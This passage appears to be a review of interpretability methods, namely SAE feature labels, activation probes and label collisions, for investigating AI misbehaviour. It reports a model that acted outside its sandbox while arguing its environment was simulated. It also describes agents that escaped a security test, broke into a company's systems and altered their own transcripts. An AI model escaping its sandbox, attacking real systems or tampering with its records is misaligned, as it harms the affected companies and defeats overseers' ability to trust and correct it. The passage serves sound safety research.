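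Anthropic considered these results only weakly suggestive. In its answers to later questions, the model argued that its environment was simulated. Some descriptions of these answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", which sounds like evidence of bad faith, but the tool may simply have described the text.

To test causes, the investigators edited the transcript and let the model continue from that point:

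| Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the action | Stopped 90% of the time |
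| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

In the first row, strong evidence that the model was not in a simulation changed what it said far more than what it did. So even if a feature accurately labeled "this is a simulation" had been active throughout, that would not be enough to conclude that the model attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. The last two rows suggest that the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also influenced its behavior.

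These experiments also have limits, since an edited transcript may differ from the original situation in unintended ways. Anthropic still placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training.

### Labels as reading aids

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) gives labels a smaller role. Tatsat and Shater read the activations of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before an agent's next step. One probe, a simple classifier, uses SAE features to predict whether the step needs an outside tool, and another predicts how risky the tool's action will be.

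The researchers trained the probes on records of agents using tools, so the predictions don't depend on the features' labels. A language model then labeled a few selected features from their top-activating examples. These labels help people understand a warning, but an incorrect label wouldn't change the warning.

Tatsat and Shater are equally careful in interpreting their ablation test. They set the most important features to zero and reran the probe to see whether its prediction changed. This shows which features the probe relies on, but not which ones the agent relies on, because the change never reaches the agent. To test the agent's decision, a researcher would have to change the features while the model generates its action.

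A probe trained directly on the model's activations predicted better than one that used SAE features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them one at a time. That benefit depends partly on the labels, so a company that uses labels to explain a blocked transaction would need to check them on its own agents' records.

### One label for many features

A label that passes every check described so far may still not distinguish one feature from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small language models and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision.

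The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features in 18 layers. According to the researchers' notes, some of these features fired in algebra or scientific writing, some fired in several languages, and some predicted words such as "are" and "were".

Each label covered 3.07 features on average, but this understates the problem for someone who starts from a feature, because most features are in the larger groups. Based on the group sizes that McCann lists, the label of a randomly picked feature covers at least 20 features on average.

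The rate of repeated labels in a whole autoencoder could be lower, because nearly all the most common labels in this collection concern singular and plural words. A sample with more varied subjects would probably have fewer repeats. On the other hand, McCann counted only identical labels, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) counted as different.

Labels shared by several features can mislead an investigator in two ways. An investigator who searches for "deception" may switch off one of many features with that name and see no change, even though others affect the behaviour. Or the behaviour may change, and the investigator may attribute this to "the deception feature" when only one of the features with that name has that effect. A report should therefore give a feature's layer and number along with its label.

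Detection scores don't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" can predict the activations of many features equally well. McCann proposes a discrimination score to expose it. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer compares a text on which only f fires with one on which only g fires:

discrimination = average over g of P(the scorer rates f's text as the better fit for f's label)

A label that describes both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet tested the score. Under the suggested settings, it would need roughly 32 times as many judgments per feature as one detection score.

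### What evidence would close the gap?

An explanation such as "the model hid the file because it wanted to avoid detection" combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The feature was unusually active | Its activations in similar transcripts where the model behaved well |
| The label fits the feature here | Recall and precision on the kind of text under investigation |
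| The feature affects the behaviour | Steering in both directions, compared with random directions of equal strength |
| The concept explains the behaviour | Edits that change the concept and little else, with a check on both the feature and the behaviour |

Top-activating examples from web text don't directly support any of these claims, but they suggest which concept to use in the tests. The swapping tests on GPT-2 neurons showed that interventions matter even when a label predicts activations well.

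Steering a feature strongly enough can make a model misbehave in ways it never would otherwise, so an increase in misbehaviour doesn't prove that the feature caused the original incident. Reducing the feature's activation in the original situation is a more relevant test, but a null result doesn't rule the feature out, because another feature may have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues come closest to meeting the full list, in a case they describe as relatively straightforward. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could detect it easily, and a short period of fine-tuning had caused it. An investigator studying a single strange action by a model that has been through months of varied training has none of these advantages.

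### Where the tools stand in December 2026

Some major investigations have used no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated by reading roughly 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability". The outside investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

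The agents in that case had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes is therefore worth having, even from imperfect tools.

Research teams have changed their plans accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The reasons given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and find its root causes, and newer models' ability to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

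For years, the Anthropic team mainly tried to break models into interpretable components, such as SAE features with their labels, and explain how these work together. Lindsey reports that a complete account of this kind has proven difficult, and that translating activations directly into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
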